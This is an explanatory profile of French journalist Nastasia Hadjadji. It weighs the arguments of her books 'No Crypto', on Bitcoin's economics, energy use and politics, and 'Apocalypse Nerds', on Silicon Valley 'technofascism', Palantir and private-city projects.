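# Nastasia Hadjadji: French technology journalist, author of "No Crypto" and co-author of "Apocalypse Nerds"

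## Who is Nastasia Hadjadji, and what does she report on?

Nastasia Hadjadji is a French journalist and columnist who covers the political economy of digital technology: who owns it, who profits from it, and which political ideas accompany it. She has published two books with Divergences, a Paris press. *No Crypto* (2023) argues against Bitcoin and the cryptocurrency industry. *Apocalypse Nerds* (September 2025), which she wrote with the journalist Olivier Tesquet, argues that part of the Silicon Valley elite is pursuing a political project that the two journalists call "technofascism".

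Readers outside France will mostly meet her name through the word "technofascism". She and Tesquet presented the book at a public talk in Switzerland on 28 September 2025, within weeks of its publication, and the hosts announced the talk in English in AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025). In Quebec, Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, counts the book among the recent works that have deepened the concept. Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026), in *L'avenir du technofascisme*, a long interview with the online review La Grande Conversation, mention an exchange with Fred Turner, the Stanford historian of Silicon Valley's roots in the counterculture. Tesquet says that their views and Turner's converge. By Hadjadji's account, Turner is glad to hear Europeans speak of technofascism because a European voice on American events carries weight in the United States.

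### Outlets and working method

Hadjadji has worked with the dailies Le Monde and Libération, the magazine Usbek & Rica, Synth, a newsletter critical of technology, and the television programme Tracks. The best list of these outlets is Nuits Sonores' *Nastasia Hadjadji* (2025), published by a Lyon music festival that put her on its debate programme on 29 May 2025. It uses the verb "collaborate", which in the French press usually suggests freelance work, and mentions no staff post. Like the note that introduces her in La Grande Conversation, it leaves out her education. It doesn't date these collaborations, so the datable part of her career begins with *No Crypto* in 2023.

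Paul Haupterl's review in the left-wing journal Contretemps, *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, describes that book as a wide journalistic investigation that draws on an international community of "crypto-critics". They include academics (Oliver Jutel, Tonantzin Carmona), journalists (Jacob Silverman, Amy Castor) and software engineers (David Gerard, Stephen Diehl, Molly White). Haupterl regrets the absence of social scientists who spend months among people who use cryptocurrencies, and thinks their work might have softened some of her conclusions. His complaint is reasonable. Hadjadji openly sides with the critics, and critics of an industry are good at finding its frauds and hidden harms but less likely to notice ordinary users who benefit from it.

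### What she was writing about

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset whose transactions are recorded on a shared ledger, called a blockchain, instead of in a bank's books. Bitcoin was the first to succeed and is still the largest. It dates from 31 October 2008, when someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a paper online describing how such a system could work. *Le bitcoin* (2023), a short explainer from the Banque de France, the French central bank, describes bitcoin as unusual because its users exchange units that the system creates out of nothing, instead of euros or dollars, and because no easily identifiable central body is in charge.

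An ordinary bank transfer works because the bank keeps the accounts and everybody accepts its version. Bitcoin has no bank. Anyone can download and read the ledger, and computers all over the world hold copies. Users need a way to agree on who may write the next entry, since a dishonest writer could spend the same coin twice. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers collect recent transactions into a "block" and compete to solve a calculation that takes a lot of computing power. The first to find an answer adds its block to the chain and earns new bitcoins, which is why people call the activity mining. The other computers then check the answer, which takes little computing power. Anyone who wanted to rewrite an old entry would have to redo all the calculations since then, and do them faster than the rest of the network combined.

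Mining protects the ledger by requiring a lot of computation, which is also why it uses so much electricity. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has switched to proof of stake, which picks validators by the amount of the currency they hold and uses far less energy.

When Haupterl wrote, about fifteen years after Nakamoto's paper, estimates of the number of cryptocurrencies ran from 7,000 to a little over 20,000. Most were worth next to nothing. Bitcoin alone made up about half of a total market of roughly $1 trillion, compared with some $618 trillion for financial derivatives. Haupterl concludes that the fascination with cryptocurrencies is out of all proportion to the money involved. The sums have since grown, and TSE Mag's *Is cryptocurrency a bright idea?* (2025), from the Toulouse School of Economics, calls Bitcoin by itself a trillion-dollar sensation. The magazine still doubts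 that cryptocurrencies will replace money, because most are too volatile to store value reliably and nobody wants a salary or rent set in something that can swing by 10%.

Hadjadji made a similar argument as a guest on *Le code a changé*, Xavier de La Porte's podcast about digital life for the public radio station France Inter. One listener, martoni (2024), wrote up her points in *Pourquoi le rêve du bitcoin est fini*, posted on 9 September 2024 on LinuxFr, a French site for free-software enthusiasts. The listener had half believed in a currency that needed no state, and had picked up a free bitcoin in the early days, forgotten it on an old computer and sold it during the bubble.

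In martoni's summary, Hadjadji argues that Bitcoin has broken its promises. She says it does not work as money, because transfers are slow and fees are too high for everyday payments. It is not clean, because miners settle where electricity is cheap, and often dirty, and take it ahead of local needs. It is not decentralised in practice, because a handful of firms do most of the mining and most people who trade bitcoins use a platform rather than their own machines. She also says it resembles a Ponzi scheme, in which newcomers' money pays earlier investors.

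martoni explains this last charge by saying that the number of bitcoins no longer grows, which is wrong. Miners still create new ones, and will go on doing so until the total approaches its ceiling of 21 million. It's unclear whether the slip is Hadjadji's or the listener's, and it makes little difference to the argument, since early holders can cash in at a profit only if later buyers pay more, whether or not the supply is growing.

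### From Bitcoin to Silicon Valley

This subject led fairly directly to her second book. In an interview with La Grande Conversation, published on 19 January 2026, she says that she had already begun to trace the links between reactionary thought and the technology industry in *No Crypto*. She focused on cryptocurrency because so many of the same people, "the Andreessens, the Thiels, the Musks", had joined in the excitement over it. Its history also leads back to the Cypherpunks, activists who from the late 1980s promoted cryptography as a defence against state surveillance. Their admirers remember them as anarchists, but Hadjadji thinks they were right-wing anarchists who read Ayn Rand and the Austrian economists and wanted the market to run society.

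The published interview quotes Hadjadji speaking of "cyberpunks" at the end of the 1960s, which seems to conflate the Cypherpunks with the Californian counterculture they came out of. Her book is more precise about the dates, according to Haupterl's account of it. In the book, the Cypherpunks drift towards libertarian politics from the late 1980s, and their mailing list, founded in 1992, brings together Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks, and the future investor Marc Andreessen.

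Libertarianism is the view that markets and individual choice should replace most of what the state does. In its traditional form, it is as permissive about morals as about business. Hadjadji gives the examples of prostitution, guns and drugs, all of which a consistent libertarian would leave to the individual. Paleolibertarianism instead combines free-market economics with social conservatism and hierarchy. According to Hadjadji and Tesquet, American libertarians of the 1980s and 1990s were marginal and needed allies, whom they found among conservatives on the right of the Republican Party. The movement's main base then shifted from the think tanks of Washington to the Mises Institute in Alabama. This may overstate the shift, since the Cato Institute in Washington still defends the older, more tolerant version. But the alliance did happen, and Hadjadji and Tesquet think that most French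 commentators missed it. France has almost no libertarian tradition, so people there took the word to mean only a liking for markets and personal freedom.

Hadjadji and Tesquet also want to correct the picture of Silicon Valley as a Democratic stronghold. They understand where it came from, since Google was close to the Obama administration, employees around San Francisco vote Democratic, and Republicans complained for years that progressive platforms were censoring them. But none of this shows what the owners and investors think. Hadjadji says that she and Tesquet are not the first to look into this. She credits Sylvie Laurent's short book *La Contre-révolution californienne*, which discusses figures such as George Gilder, a champion of the digital revolution who held that women belonged at home while the great entrepreneurs did their work.

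Four men come up constantly in her work. Peter Thiel is an investor and a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence services. He also paid for much of J.D. Vance's winning Senate campaign in 2022. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Hadjadji calls the great paymaster of the crypto industry. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social network X and has publicly backed the far-right AfD party in Germany. Curtis Yarvin, a blogger without a comparable fortune, is associated with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement that rejects the political legacy of the Enlightenment. He wants a monarch to govern the way a chief executive runs a company.

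Others apply the label more widely. A bookshop in Montreuil, just outside Paris, invited the two authors to a discussion on 8 October 2025. Its announcement, Café-Librairie Michèle Firk's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025), adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sam Altman of OpenAI to the same "sinister gallery of nerds". Bostrom and Yarvin are so different that a label covering both must be loose.

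### Olivier Tesquet and the second book

Olivier Tesquet, who belongs to the investigations unit of the French culture and television weekly Télérama, came to these people through years of work on surveillance technology. Tesquet says Palantir's real product is the ability to make sense of data, so a customer who cancels the contract keeps the data but can no longer do much with them. Tesquet cites the company's dispute with the New York police as an example.

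The two published the book in September 2025 and spent the autumn explaining it, largely to audiences already critical of the industry. Trench Tech (2025), a podcast on the ethics of technology, recorded them on 4 September. They described the ideologues, then discussed cases in American migration policy, surveillance and the privatisation of state functions, and how these models might spread to Europe. Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, an episode of the podcast *Minuit dans le siècle*, framed the subject in terms of class, with its host treating the technofascists as both a constellation of ideas and a fraction of the bourgeoisie.

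In the January 2026 interview, Tesquet dwells on the apocalyptic mood of these men, their talk of collapse and their fear of the present. Hadjadji answers that her own reading is "more Marxist". She thinks too much attention to ideology can hide a fairly ordinary pursuit of money. When Thiel quotes the Bible, she looks at what he owns, above all Palantir, which now has contracts across the American government. This habit is useful in a reporter because it connects the book's stranger characters to facts a reader can check. But it can also lead her to overstate her case, as when she says in the same answer that defence has become the main source of growth for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their accounts don't support this, since advertising and cloud computing bring in far more.

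Later in the interview, she is asked whether the American pattern could repeat itself in France. She says campaign finance law is one real obstacle, because French donors cannot give as much as American donors can. Tesquet gives the example of Pierre-Édouard Stérin, a billionaire who aspires to be a French Thiel, whose Périclès project has to work outside election campaigns, through training, networks and the media, because of this law.

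To show the power of money in the United States, Hadjadji points to the hundreds of millions of dollars that the technology industry, led by crypto, spent on the 2024 elections. She calls this spending decisive in Donald Trump's re-election. The spending is documented, but her claim that it was decisive is harder to defend. Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest political fund, spent on congressional races and stayed out of the presidential contest. Elon Musk did spend heavily to support Trump, but nobody has shown that Trump would have lost without that money.

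## What does "No Crypto" argue, and how well does it hold up?

*No Crypto* came out in 2023, after Bitcoin had lost more than 60% of its value during 2022 and both Terra and FTX had gone bankrupt, according to L’Express' *On The Cluster of Charlatans, Zero Interest Rate Virgins, & Crypto Tumors* (2023). In six short chapters, Hadjadji argues that the spread of cryptocurrencies among ordinary savers is an economic, ecological and political danger. Her criticisms of Bitcoin as money and of its electricity use have held up well. Her account of its politics is harder to judge because so much of it relies on the technology's origins.

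### The believers and their ancestors

Hadjadji begins by describing Bitcoin as a kind of cult. Its founder vanished in 2010, which made him easy to worship, and its followers have their own slogans, such as "HODL", which means never selling, and "DYOR" ("do your own research"), which they tell sceptics. According to Haupterl's summary of the chapter, Hadjadji sorts the followers into six groups. The opportunists are financiers who admit they are in it for the money. The pioneers, mostly well-off men, bought early. The ideologues read Hayek and Ayn Rand, while the idealists are left-wingers who hope a people's Bitcoin could prevent another bank rescue like the one in 2008. The rebels came late and fear missing their one chance to get rich. The mystics include Maren Altman, who gives astrological forecasts of crypto prices on TikTok.

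This is one of the better parts of the book, but it also creates a problem for the later chapters. The idealists and the rebels have quite different aims from the ideologues, but when Hadjadji turns to politics, she treats the ideologues' views as everyone's.

This chapter also contains a slip. Hadjadji writes that Nakamoto mined 22,000 blocks between 2008 and 2010, worth a little over €50 billion "at the time". Haupterl finds the sentence ambiguous. Miners then received 50 bitcoins per block, so 22,000 blocks yielded 1.1 million coins, which were worth about €50 billion in 2021 and very little in 2010.

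The second chapter traces the ideologues back to the Cypherpunks. One turning point is a 1987 speech by a cypherpunk named Hammill at the Future Freedom Conference, a libertarian gathering. Another is Bill Clinton's 1996 telecommunications law, which galvanised people who wanted the internet to stay ungovernable. Meanwhile they kept trying to build electronic money. David Chaum's e-cash dates from 1990, and Nick Szabo worked on Bit Gold from 1998 to 2005. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American authorities grew suspicious of anonymous payments, and by the end of the decade currencies such as e-gold, which holders could convert into gold, had failed. Hadjadji sees a contradiction in the effort, since these people wanted a monetary institution without an institution.

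The 2008 financial crisis gave them an audience. Governments rescued the banks at public expense, and Nakamoto's paper appeared that autumn. Bitcoin rose from $1,000 in 2013 to $20,000 in 2017, and the industry's leaders began to court the financiers and central bankers whom the movement had denounced. Libertarians call getting rich through powerful connections "crony capitalism", and Hadjadji points out that crypto's new rich quickly took to it.

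Few of Bitcoin's supporters would dispute these origins. A 2018 note on Bitcoin from the French think tank Institut Sapiens reprints Timothy May's *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) and Eric Hughes's cypherpunk manifesto (1993) alongside extracts from Nakamoto's paper. Alexandre Stachtchenko, a former blockchain director at KPMG, now heads the National Bitcoin Institute, which promotes Bitcoin in France. He recalls in Bitstack's *Bitcoin is a disaster* that the community he joined was either very technical or very libertarian, even anarchist.

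### Fraud and the greater fool

The third chapter is about scandals. Ruja Ignatova promised thousands of small investors huge returns on a currency called OneCoin, then disappeared. Mark Karpelès ran Mt. Gox, an exchange that collapsed in 2014 with its customers' bitcoins missing. According to Haupterl's summary, Karpelès diverted the money. That goes too far, because a Tokyo court acquitted him of embezzlement in 2019 and convicted him only of falsifying records.

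Hadjadji argues more broadly that crypto has no safety net. An ordinary bank that runs short of cash can borrow from a central bank, and deposit insurance protects its customers, but a crypto exchange in trouble depends on the goodwill of its competitors. In 2022 such goodwill was not enough to save TerraUSD, a coin whose makers had promised it would stay at one dollar, or the exchange FTX, whose fall left its rival Binance close to a monopoly. Hadjadji also blames these failures for the emergency sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, but this claim is much less convincing, because Credit Suisse had lost its clients' confidence through years of scandals that had little to do with crypto.

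Doing without a bank can also put people in physical danger, because a thief who gets their passwords can take everything at once. In April 2026, Les News Eco's *Crypto-monnaies* reported more than forty kidnappings and confinements linked to cryptocurrencies since the start of the year.

Hadjadji then turns to the "greater fool" theory, which she takes from the crypto critic David Gerard. According to this theory, you make money on a token only by finding a bigger fool who will pay more for it than you did. She writes that shares, bonds and official currencies have an intrinsic economic value that tokens lack.

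A bond that pays €5 a year forever illustrates her point about bonds and shares. An investor who wants a 5% return will pay €100 for it (5 ÷ 0.05) and never needs to sell it. Bitcoin pays nothing, so the same calculation gives it a value of zero.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who had written a foreword for a book by the Bitcoin advocate Saifedean Ammous, took this further in a 2021 paper. If there is a 1% chance each year that people lose interest in Bitcoin for good, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%, and over a long enough period it falls towards zero. A company may fail too, but it can pay its shareholders before then. Bitcoin's holders get nothing along the way, so if every buyer reasoned backwards from the end, nobody would pay anything today. When CoinDesk (2021) asked Ammous for a reply, he said only "cry harder". A better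 reply would have been that buyers don't look that far ahead, and that some want bitcoins for something other than resale, such as making a payment that no bank can block.

Haupterl, who criticizes the theory from the left, argues that Hadjadji is wrong to contrast shares and bonds with crypto as real value against false. In Marxist terms, shares and bonds are "fictitious capital" too, meaning paper claims that trade at speculative prices of their own. He is right that a share price is partly a bet on what other people will pay. But fictitious capital in Marx's sense is a claim on future income, and Bitcoin gives its holder no such claim. The objection works better against what she says about official money, since a euro in your pocket pays no income either. She ties the euro's value to the wealth and influence of the economy behind it, but a more direct explanation is that people owe their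 taxes in euros and a central bank tries to keep prices steady. These are good reasons to hold euros, but they don't make the euro's value intrinsic.

Some economists still argue much as she does. In Le Blob's short film *Cryptocurrencies* (2026), which sets Stachtchenko against Nicolas Dufrêne, director of the Rousseau Institute think tank, Dufrêne says that even speculation in raw materials is based on something tangible, while crypto has nothing anchored in the real economy. TSE Mag warns that highly speculative prices can crash suddenly, but treats blockchain as an impressive innovation with uses beyond currency. Haupterl adds that crypto has given ordinary people access to the kind of speculative gains that are largely reserved for a financial elite in traditional markets. That is true, but if Dufrêne is right that 83% of small holders have lost money in recent years, most of them haven't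 benefited much so far.

Bitcoin's price has still embarrassed the critics. By December 2023 it was near $44,000, up about 170% in a year, and Roberts (2023), in *Crypto’s return puts no-coiner critics in an awkward spot*, wrote that the people who had declared crypto dead now had to explain themselves. In March 2024 it moved between €50,000 and €65,000, compared with €300 in November 2015, according to TSE's *Cryptocurrencies* (2024). On 4 December 2026, Les News Eco reported, it fell to about €46,000 amid doubts that its encryption could withstand artificial intelligence and quantum computers. At that price, someone who bought in 2015 still had about 150 times their money, while anyone who had bought in March 2024 and held on was losing money. The greater fool theory predicts that early buyers will do well for as long as new ones keep arriving, so a rising price was never evidence against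 it.

### Electricity and the concentration of mining

Chapter four deals with proof-of-work mining, in which miners compete in a guessing game. Each block has a short header containing a reference to the previous block and a spare number that the miner can change at will. The miner's machine puts the header through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number that looks random. If the result is below a certain target, the miner wins. If not, the machine changes the spare number and tries again, trillions of times a second on modern equipment. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning the next block equals its share of all the network's guesses.

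The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, so that a new block arrives about every ten minutes. The puzzle's difficulty therefore follows the network's total computing power, rising when miners add machines and falling when they switch them off. Haupterl is mistaken in writing that it rises with the number of bitcoins already in circulation.

Mining concentrates for fairly ordinary business reasons. Specialised machines called ASICs made home computers useless for mining long ago, and companies that buy them in bulk and find cheap electricity pay less for each guess. A miner with a millionth of the network's power would win a block about once every nineteen years, so small miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards. Haupterl reports that five companies control 85% of the computing power, but figures like this usually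 refer to pools. Pool operators choose which transactions go into a block, but they don't own most of the machines, and their members can leave. Even so, mining is far from the network of equals that Bitcoin's supporters promised.

The same competition explains Bitcoin's electricity use. Miners add machines until their costs approach the value of the reward. Since April 2024, each block has paid 3.125 new bitcoins, which makes about 450 a day, or more than $8 billion a year at $50,000 a coin. Because better chips don't lower that sum, miners use them to make more guesses for the same money, the puzzle gets harder, and the electricity bill stays roughly the same. Hadjadji calls this a rebound effect, and for Bitcoin she is right. According to TSE Mag, proof of work can consume more electricity than entire countries.

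Her main example is Texas, where she says the mines hurt residents in four ways. The companies get tax breaks, and their demand pushes up the price of electricity. The state pays them to switch off during heatwaves, and because they don't always do so, residents may face power cuts.

Her argument is weakest when she extends it from Bitcoin to all cryptocurrencies. Proof of stake replaces the race with a lottery among people who have put up coins as a deposit, so participants gain nothing by using more electricity. Ethereum made the switch in September 2022, before the book came out, and cut its energy use by nearly 100%. Hadjadji knows about such systems, yet she concludes on ecological grounds that blockchains have no place in the future and that society should "slow down, disinvest and reallocate". Haupterl rightly finds this puzzling. Her complaint about energy doesn't apply to proof of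 stake, though her complaint about who holds power does, since the system gives the most influence to whoever owns the most coins.

### El Salvador and "crypto-colonialism"

In the fifth chapter, Hadjadji argues that crypto companies and rich enthusiasts treat poor countries as testing grounds. They promise to bring people without bank accounts into the financial system, but sell them a risky product with very little protection. Her main case is El Salvador, which in 2021, under President Nayib Bukele, became the first country to make bitcoin an official currency. Almost nobody used the system. It was inefficient and open to fraud, and the state, already short of money, paid $425 million to crypto advisers and contractors. The system also gave people a legal way to turn crypto into US dollars, which drained the central bank's limited reserves.

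El Salvador has since retreated, changing its law in January 2025 to secure a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Shops no longer have to accept bitcoin, nobody can pay taxes in it, and the government promised to wind down its role in Chivo, the state's bitcoin wallet. The government kept its own bitcoins, which for a time were worth far more than it had paid for them. But the book is about bitcoin as an everyday currency for Salvadorans, and the retreat supports Hadjadji on that point. It doesn't show that "colonialism" is the right word. An elected and popular president introduced the policy, and the foreign institution that forced him to back down was the IMF, which the left more often accuses of colonialism.

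Hadjadji's other "cryptopias" include Fiji, Puerto Rico and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The best-known Congolese project is a Bitcoin mine in Virunga National Park that runs on hydropower. Sébastien Gouspillou, a French miner, built it at the request of the park's director, Emmanuel de Merode, and told Bitcoin Magazine that it was the first "socially useful" mining his company had done. Jason Stearns, a Congo specialist and a friend of de Merode's, is more doubtful. In NYU CIC's *Gorillas, militias, and Bitcoin*, he admires de Merode's tenacity but warns that militias can profit from hydropower too, and that a free market won't by itself bring peace. The mine may well earn money for a park that needs it, which is a better outcome than El Salvador's but quite modest compared with the emancipation the industry talks about.

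### Does a right-wing origin make a right-wing technology?

In the last chapter, Hadjadji argues that Éric Zemmour, Steve Bannon and Peter Thiel all like cryptocurrencies because the ideas behind the technology are reactionary. According to La Vie des idées (2018), Nakamoto complained that ordinary money requires people to trust central banks, which have often betrayed that trust. Hadjadji thinks a system that promises to make trust unnecessary assumes a society in which nobody can rely on anybody. She adds that hatred of central banks and the belief that inflation comes only from creating money are right-wing. When crypto's promoters praise decentralisation, she thinks they mean a world run by unregulated markets.

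Stachtchenko answers this in the Le Blob film, though he doesn't mention Hadjadji, and she does not seem to have replied publicly to him or to Haupterl. He says bitcoin works without a trusted intermediary but doesn't propose a society without trust. Someone might keep 75% of their savings in a bank and the rest outside it, just in case. This is a fair reply, but he partly undermines it when he says approvingly that a state could not run a deficit of 6% a year under a bitcoin standard. That is a political programme, and Dufrêne points out that it would leave nobody able to create bitcoins to pay for hospitals or the ecological transition.

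Haupterl's objection is the more serious one. He thinks Hadjadji assumes that the origins of cryptocurrencies determine what they become, and overlooks how people use them. In Argentina, where inflation is chronic, many people buy crypto to protect their savings without caring about Ayn Rand's ideas. TSE Mag makes the same point about Argentina and Venezuela. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government and charities accepted donations in crypto, and some Russians used it to protect their savings from the falling rouble, according to Estecahandy (2022), in *Apports et limites des données numériques pour l’analyse géopolitique de l’infrastructure Bitcoin*. He cautions that the effect was limited.

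Haupterl's most interesting example is MonedaPAR, an Argentine community currency that runs on a blockchain but has no speculative market, so its users are safe from the usual frauds. The technicians who maintain it also use it to advertise their services and earn crypto income on the side, but it still shows that people can use blockchains for something other than speculation, and Hadjadji leaves such uses out.

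Left-wing critics can reject Bitcoin without relying on Hadjadji's argument about its origins. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, was fascinated by the blockchain algorithm in 2011, but in DiEM25's *Why Bitcoin is not a socialist’s ally* he turned down an invitation to see Bitcoin as a road to socialism. At the end of *No Crypto*, Hadjadji asks whether these tools can be used in a non-capitalist, non-libertarian way, and leaves the question open.

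### Washington and Brussels since 2023

Since the book came out, American politics has moved in the direction Hadjadji described. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed an order favouring the crypto industry, and on 6 March he signed another to create a national bitcoin reserve, both at odds with his first term. In *Donald Trump’s turnaround on cryptocurrencies* (2025), from the French economics research centre BETA, the academic economist Yamina Tadjeddine attributes the change to his ties with Silicon Valley "ultra-libertarians" such as Thiel, David Sacks and Elon Musk, whose ideas she considers close to the far right. Her explanation is very close to Hadjadji's thesis.

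The reserve consists of coins that the government had confiscated, so the state now holds as an asset a currency that its inventors designed to escape state control. Hadjadji's chapter on crony capitalism had more or less prepared her readers for this.

Money helped bring this about, but one published figure may be wrong. In *While Bitcoin Fuels World Leaders' Ambitions*, Howson (2025) says that Trump received $120 million from major crypto players. By August 2024, the campaign group Public Citizen had counted almost exactly that amount in spending by crypto companies across all federal races. Most of it went through Fairshake, an industry fund that stayed out of the presidential contest, so Howson may have credited Trump with money that went to other races. Hadjadji's claim that crypto money was decisive would be easier to defend if it were about Congress. In Ohio, Fairshake's network spent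 about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a leading critic of the industry, and he lost by less than four points. Still, Trump's large victory in the state probably contributed more to Brown's defeat than the spending did.

Europe, by contrast, has tightened its rules, as Hadjadji urged at the end of her chapter on fraud. The European Union adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in the year her book appeared, and it has applied in full since 1 July 2026. Companies now need a licence, must meet transparency and governance standards, and must check who their customers are. According to BETA's *Crypto assets, cyber security… a busy summer in the media* (2026), only a fraction of the several thousand companies in the European market have obtained authorisation, and some grey areas remain. Tadjeddine sees crypto following the usual path of financial innovations, which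 start on the fringes and end up regulated. If she is right, regulation will make the industry safer but also more permanent, which is not what Hadjadji meant by disinvesting. The new rules have nevertheless forced Binance, the exchange that came out of 2022 with almost no rivals, to suspend its services in France, where it has two million customers according to RTL's *Toute l'actualité Cryptomonnaies*.

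## What do Hadjadji and Tesquet mean by "technofascism", and is the word justified?

While writing about crypto, Hadjadji kept meeting investors who wanted money beyond the reach of the state. By the time she and Tesquet published *Apocalypse Nerds*, some of these investors had allies in the White House, and a few were paying for private cities. The book is about what they want to replace the state with.

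The title *Apocalypse Nerds* has two sources. One is an article Peter Thiel published in the Financial Times on 10 January 2025, ten days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Thiel used "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of an unveiling, and hoped the new government would release old secrets, such as those around Kennedy's assassination and the origins of Covid. Hadjadji connects this to the name of his company Palantir, which comes from the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. The other source is the film *Apocalypse Now*. She says the bombing of Caracas in January 2026, when American forces seized Venezuela's president, looked just like the film.

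Tesquet defines technofascism as the meeting of "an authoritarian libertarianism" with a fascist-leaning exercise of power. The first comes from the technology elite and the second from the Trump administration. The word fits that alliance fairly well, but it fits less well when the two journalists apply it to individual investors, because several of them want to escape from nations altogether, whereas fascists worshipped their own nations.

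### How some libertarians came to want a king

Tesquet draws on Hans-Hermann Hoppe to explain why people who dislike government end up wanting an absolute ruler. Hoppe is an economist close to the Mises Institute, the home of paleolibertarianism. In *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001), he argues that a king has a reason to look after his country because he owns it and will leave it to his heirs, while an elected politician is like a tenant who takes what he can in a few years. Hoppe also thought a libertarian community would have to expel people with "alternative" ways of life, including communists and homosexuals.

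Tesquet's claim that Hoppe wanted a return to monarchy isn't quite right. Hoppe wrote that he was no monarchist. He thought kings did less harm than parliaments, but he preferred no state at all, with private companies selling law and security.

The blogger Curtis Yarvin turned this into a case for one-man rule. In *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, Boussac (2026) reviews *Les Lumières sombres*, a study of these writers by the political theorist Arnaud Miranda, and summarises Yarvin's scheme. Residents would agree by contract to be ruled by a state run as a company, but first someone has to break "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the journalists, academics and civil servants who he thinks prop up democracy out of self-interest. The British philosopher Nick Land gave the movement its other name, the Dark Enlightenment, in 2012. Miranda finds that its writers share five beliefs: natural hierarchies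 of race, sex and class, a dark view of human nature, hatred of democracy, a right to secede and great faith in technology.

Tesquet sees this as a European tradition that has returned from America. Burke and Joseph de Maistre attacked the French Revolution, Americans reworked their ideas, and readers in Paris and Budapest are now taking up the American versions. He notes that on a visit to Paris Yarvin met only Éric Zemmour and Renaud Camus, who coined the phrase "great replacement". Henri Verdier, one of the two interviewers at La Grande Conversation, asked whether anyone had really handed this tradition down for two centuries, or whether Hadjadji and Tesquet had included it for its intellectual beauty. Hadjadji replied that the influence is real, and pointed to Thiel's taste for René Girard and Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party.

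That is a good answer for Thiel and Yarvin, but it doesn't work for Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* thanks Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, an Italian futurist, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. Tesquet compares the list to a lucky dip and says these men care about results and very little about consistency. He is probably right, but then tracing their ideas back to Maistre can't explain much of what they do. Boussac, a historian of the United States, adds that American conservatives were already trying to fuse libertarians with traditionalists in the 1950s, around the magazine National Review. Those efforts came decades before the alliance that Hadjadji and Tesquet date to the 1980s and 1990s.

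### Emptying the state, and competing with it

Hadjadji sums up the strategy by saying that nobody overthrows a state any more; it empties out ("il s'évide"). In her account, the technofascists would keep the army and the police, automate and privatise them, and drop the welfare system.

Durand Folco finds the method in Yarvin's "butterfly revolution", a plan to seize the executive and use it to dismantle the rest of the government. He thinks Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began to carry it out. The journalist Thibault Prévost has since written a book about this episode, *Technologie du coup d'État*. In *Book club : « Technologie du coup d'État » de Thibault Prévost*, Terouinard (2026) describes the episode as one in which young engineers with laptops got hold of the federal government's data.

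Musk's DOGE team gutted USAID, the foreign aid agency, and about 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. But DOGE had disappeared by that November, eight months ahead of schedule, and federal spending had kept rising. So far this looks more like a purge of disliked agencies than the emptying of a state.

The other half of the strategy is to build rivals to the nation state. In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that people with a common ideology gather online, raise money in cryptocurrency, buy scattered pieces of land and finally seek recognition from other countries. Yarvin's version is a "patchwork" of small territories, each run as a business, and unhappy residents can move from one to another. Countries would then compete with companies on tax, regulation and security. *Apocalypse Nerds*, as quoted by Café-Librairie Michèle Firk, calls this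 "souveraineté-as-a-service", meaning sovereignty that needs neither a territory nor a people.

Gil Durán, a journalist who writes about the same circle, traces Thiel's interest to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted the collapse of nation states and the rise of rich people who answer to no state. In Organizing My Thoughts' *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, he says Thiel found his "entire worldview" in the book. That seems too simple, since Thiel also reads Girard and Schmitt.

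Very little of this exists yet. Durand Folco's main example is Starbase, a Texas village of about 300 people, most of them employees of Musk's company SpaceX. Residents voted in May 2025 to make it a town, but Texas law still applies there. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, went further. It has had indirect backing from Thiel and Andreessen, and it wrote many of its own regulations under a special Honduran law. Honduras's Congress repealed that law in 2022. Later that year Próspera's owners, who believe in private sovereignty, relied on a trade treaty between governments to claim almost $11 billion from Honduras. The country's Supreme Court struck the law down in 2024.

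Hadjadji sees American ambitions in Venezuela and Greenland as chances to create more "free cities", though in the interview she offers no evidence of such a plan for Venezuela. She is more convincing about who would be admitted to these cities. When Verdier mentioned a project that chose its citizens partly on "aesthetic" grounds, she called this a form of racism but said the real criterion was capital.

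### Palantir as a "theory of the state"

Palantir is Tesquet's best example of a company taking over government work. Thiel and his partners founded it in 2003, after American intelligence agencies had failed to put together what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA's investment fund was an early backer.

Palantir's software links databases that its customers hold separately. An immigration agency might have a person's visa record in one system, their address in another and their car registration in a third. The software combines all three in a single entry for that person, and links the person to relatives, employers and vehicles. Officials can then search this network, rank the people in it and send officers to someone's home. In April 2025 ICE, the American immigration police, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system that helps it choose whom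 to deport and keep track of who has left.

Tesquet worries about how much customers come to depend on Palantir's software. He also calls the company "a theory of the state", because he thinks its founders want government to be automatic and free of debate. For Schmitt, being sovereign meant deciding who the enemy was, and Tesquet says Palantir makes that decision constantly. Hadjadji also cites the Italian researcher Francesca Bria, whose "Authoritarian Stack" maps how such companies fit together, starting with security and defence.

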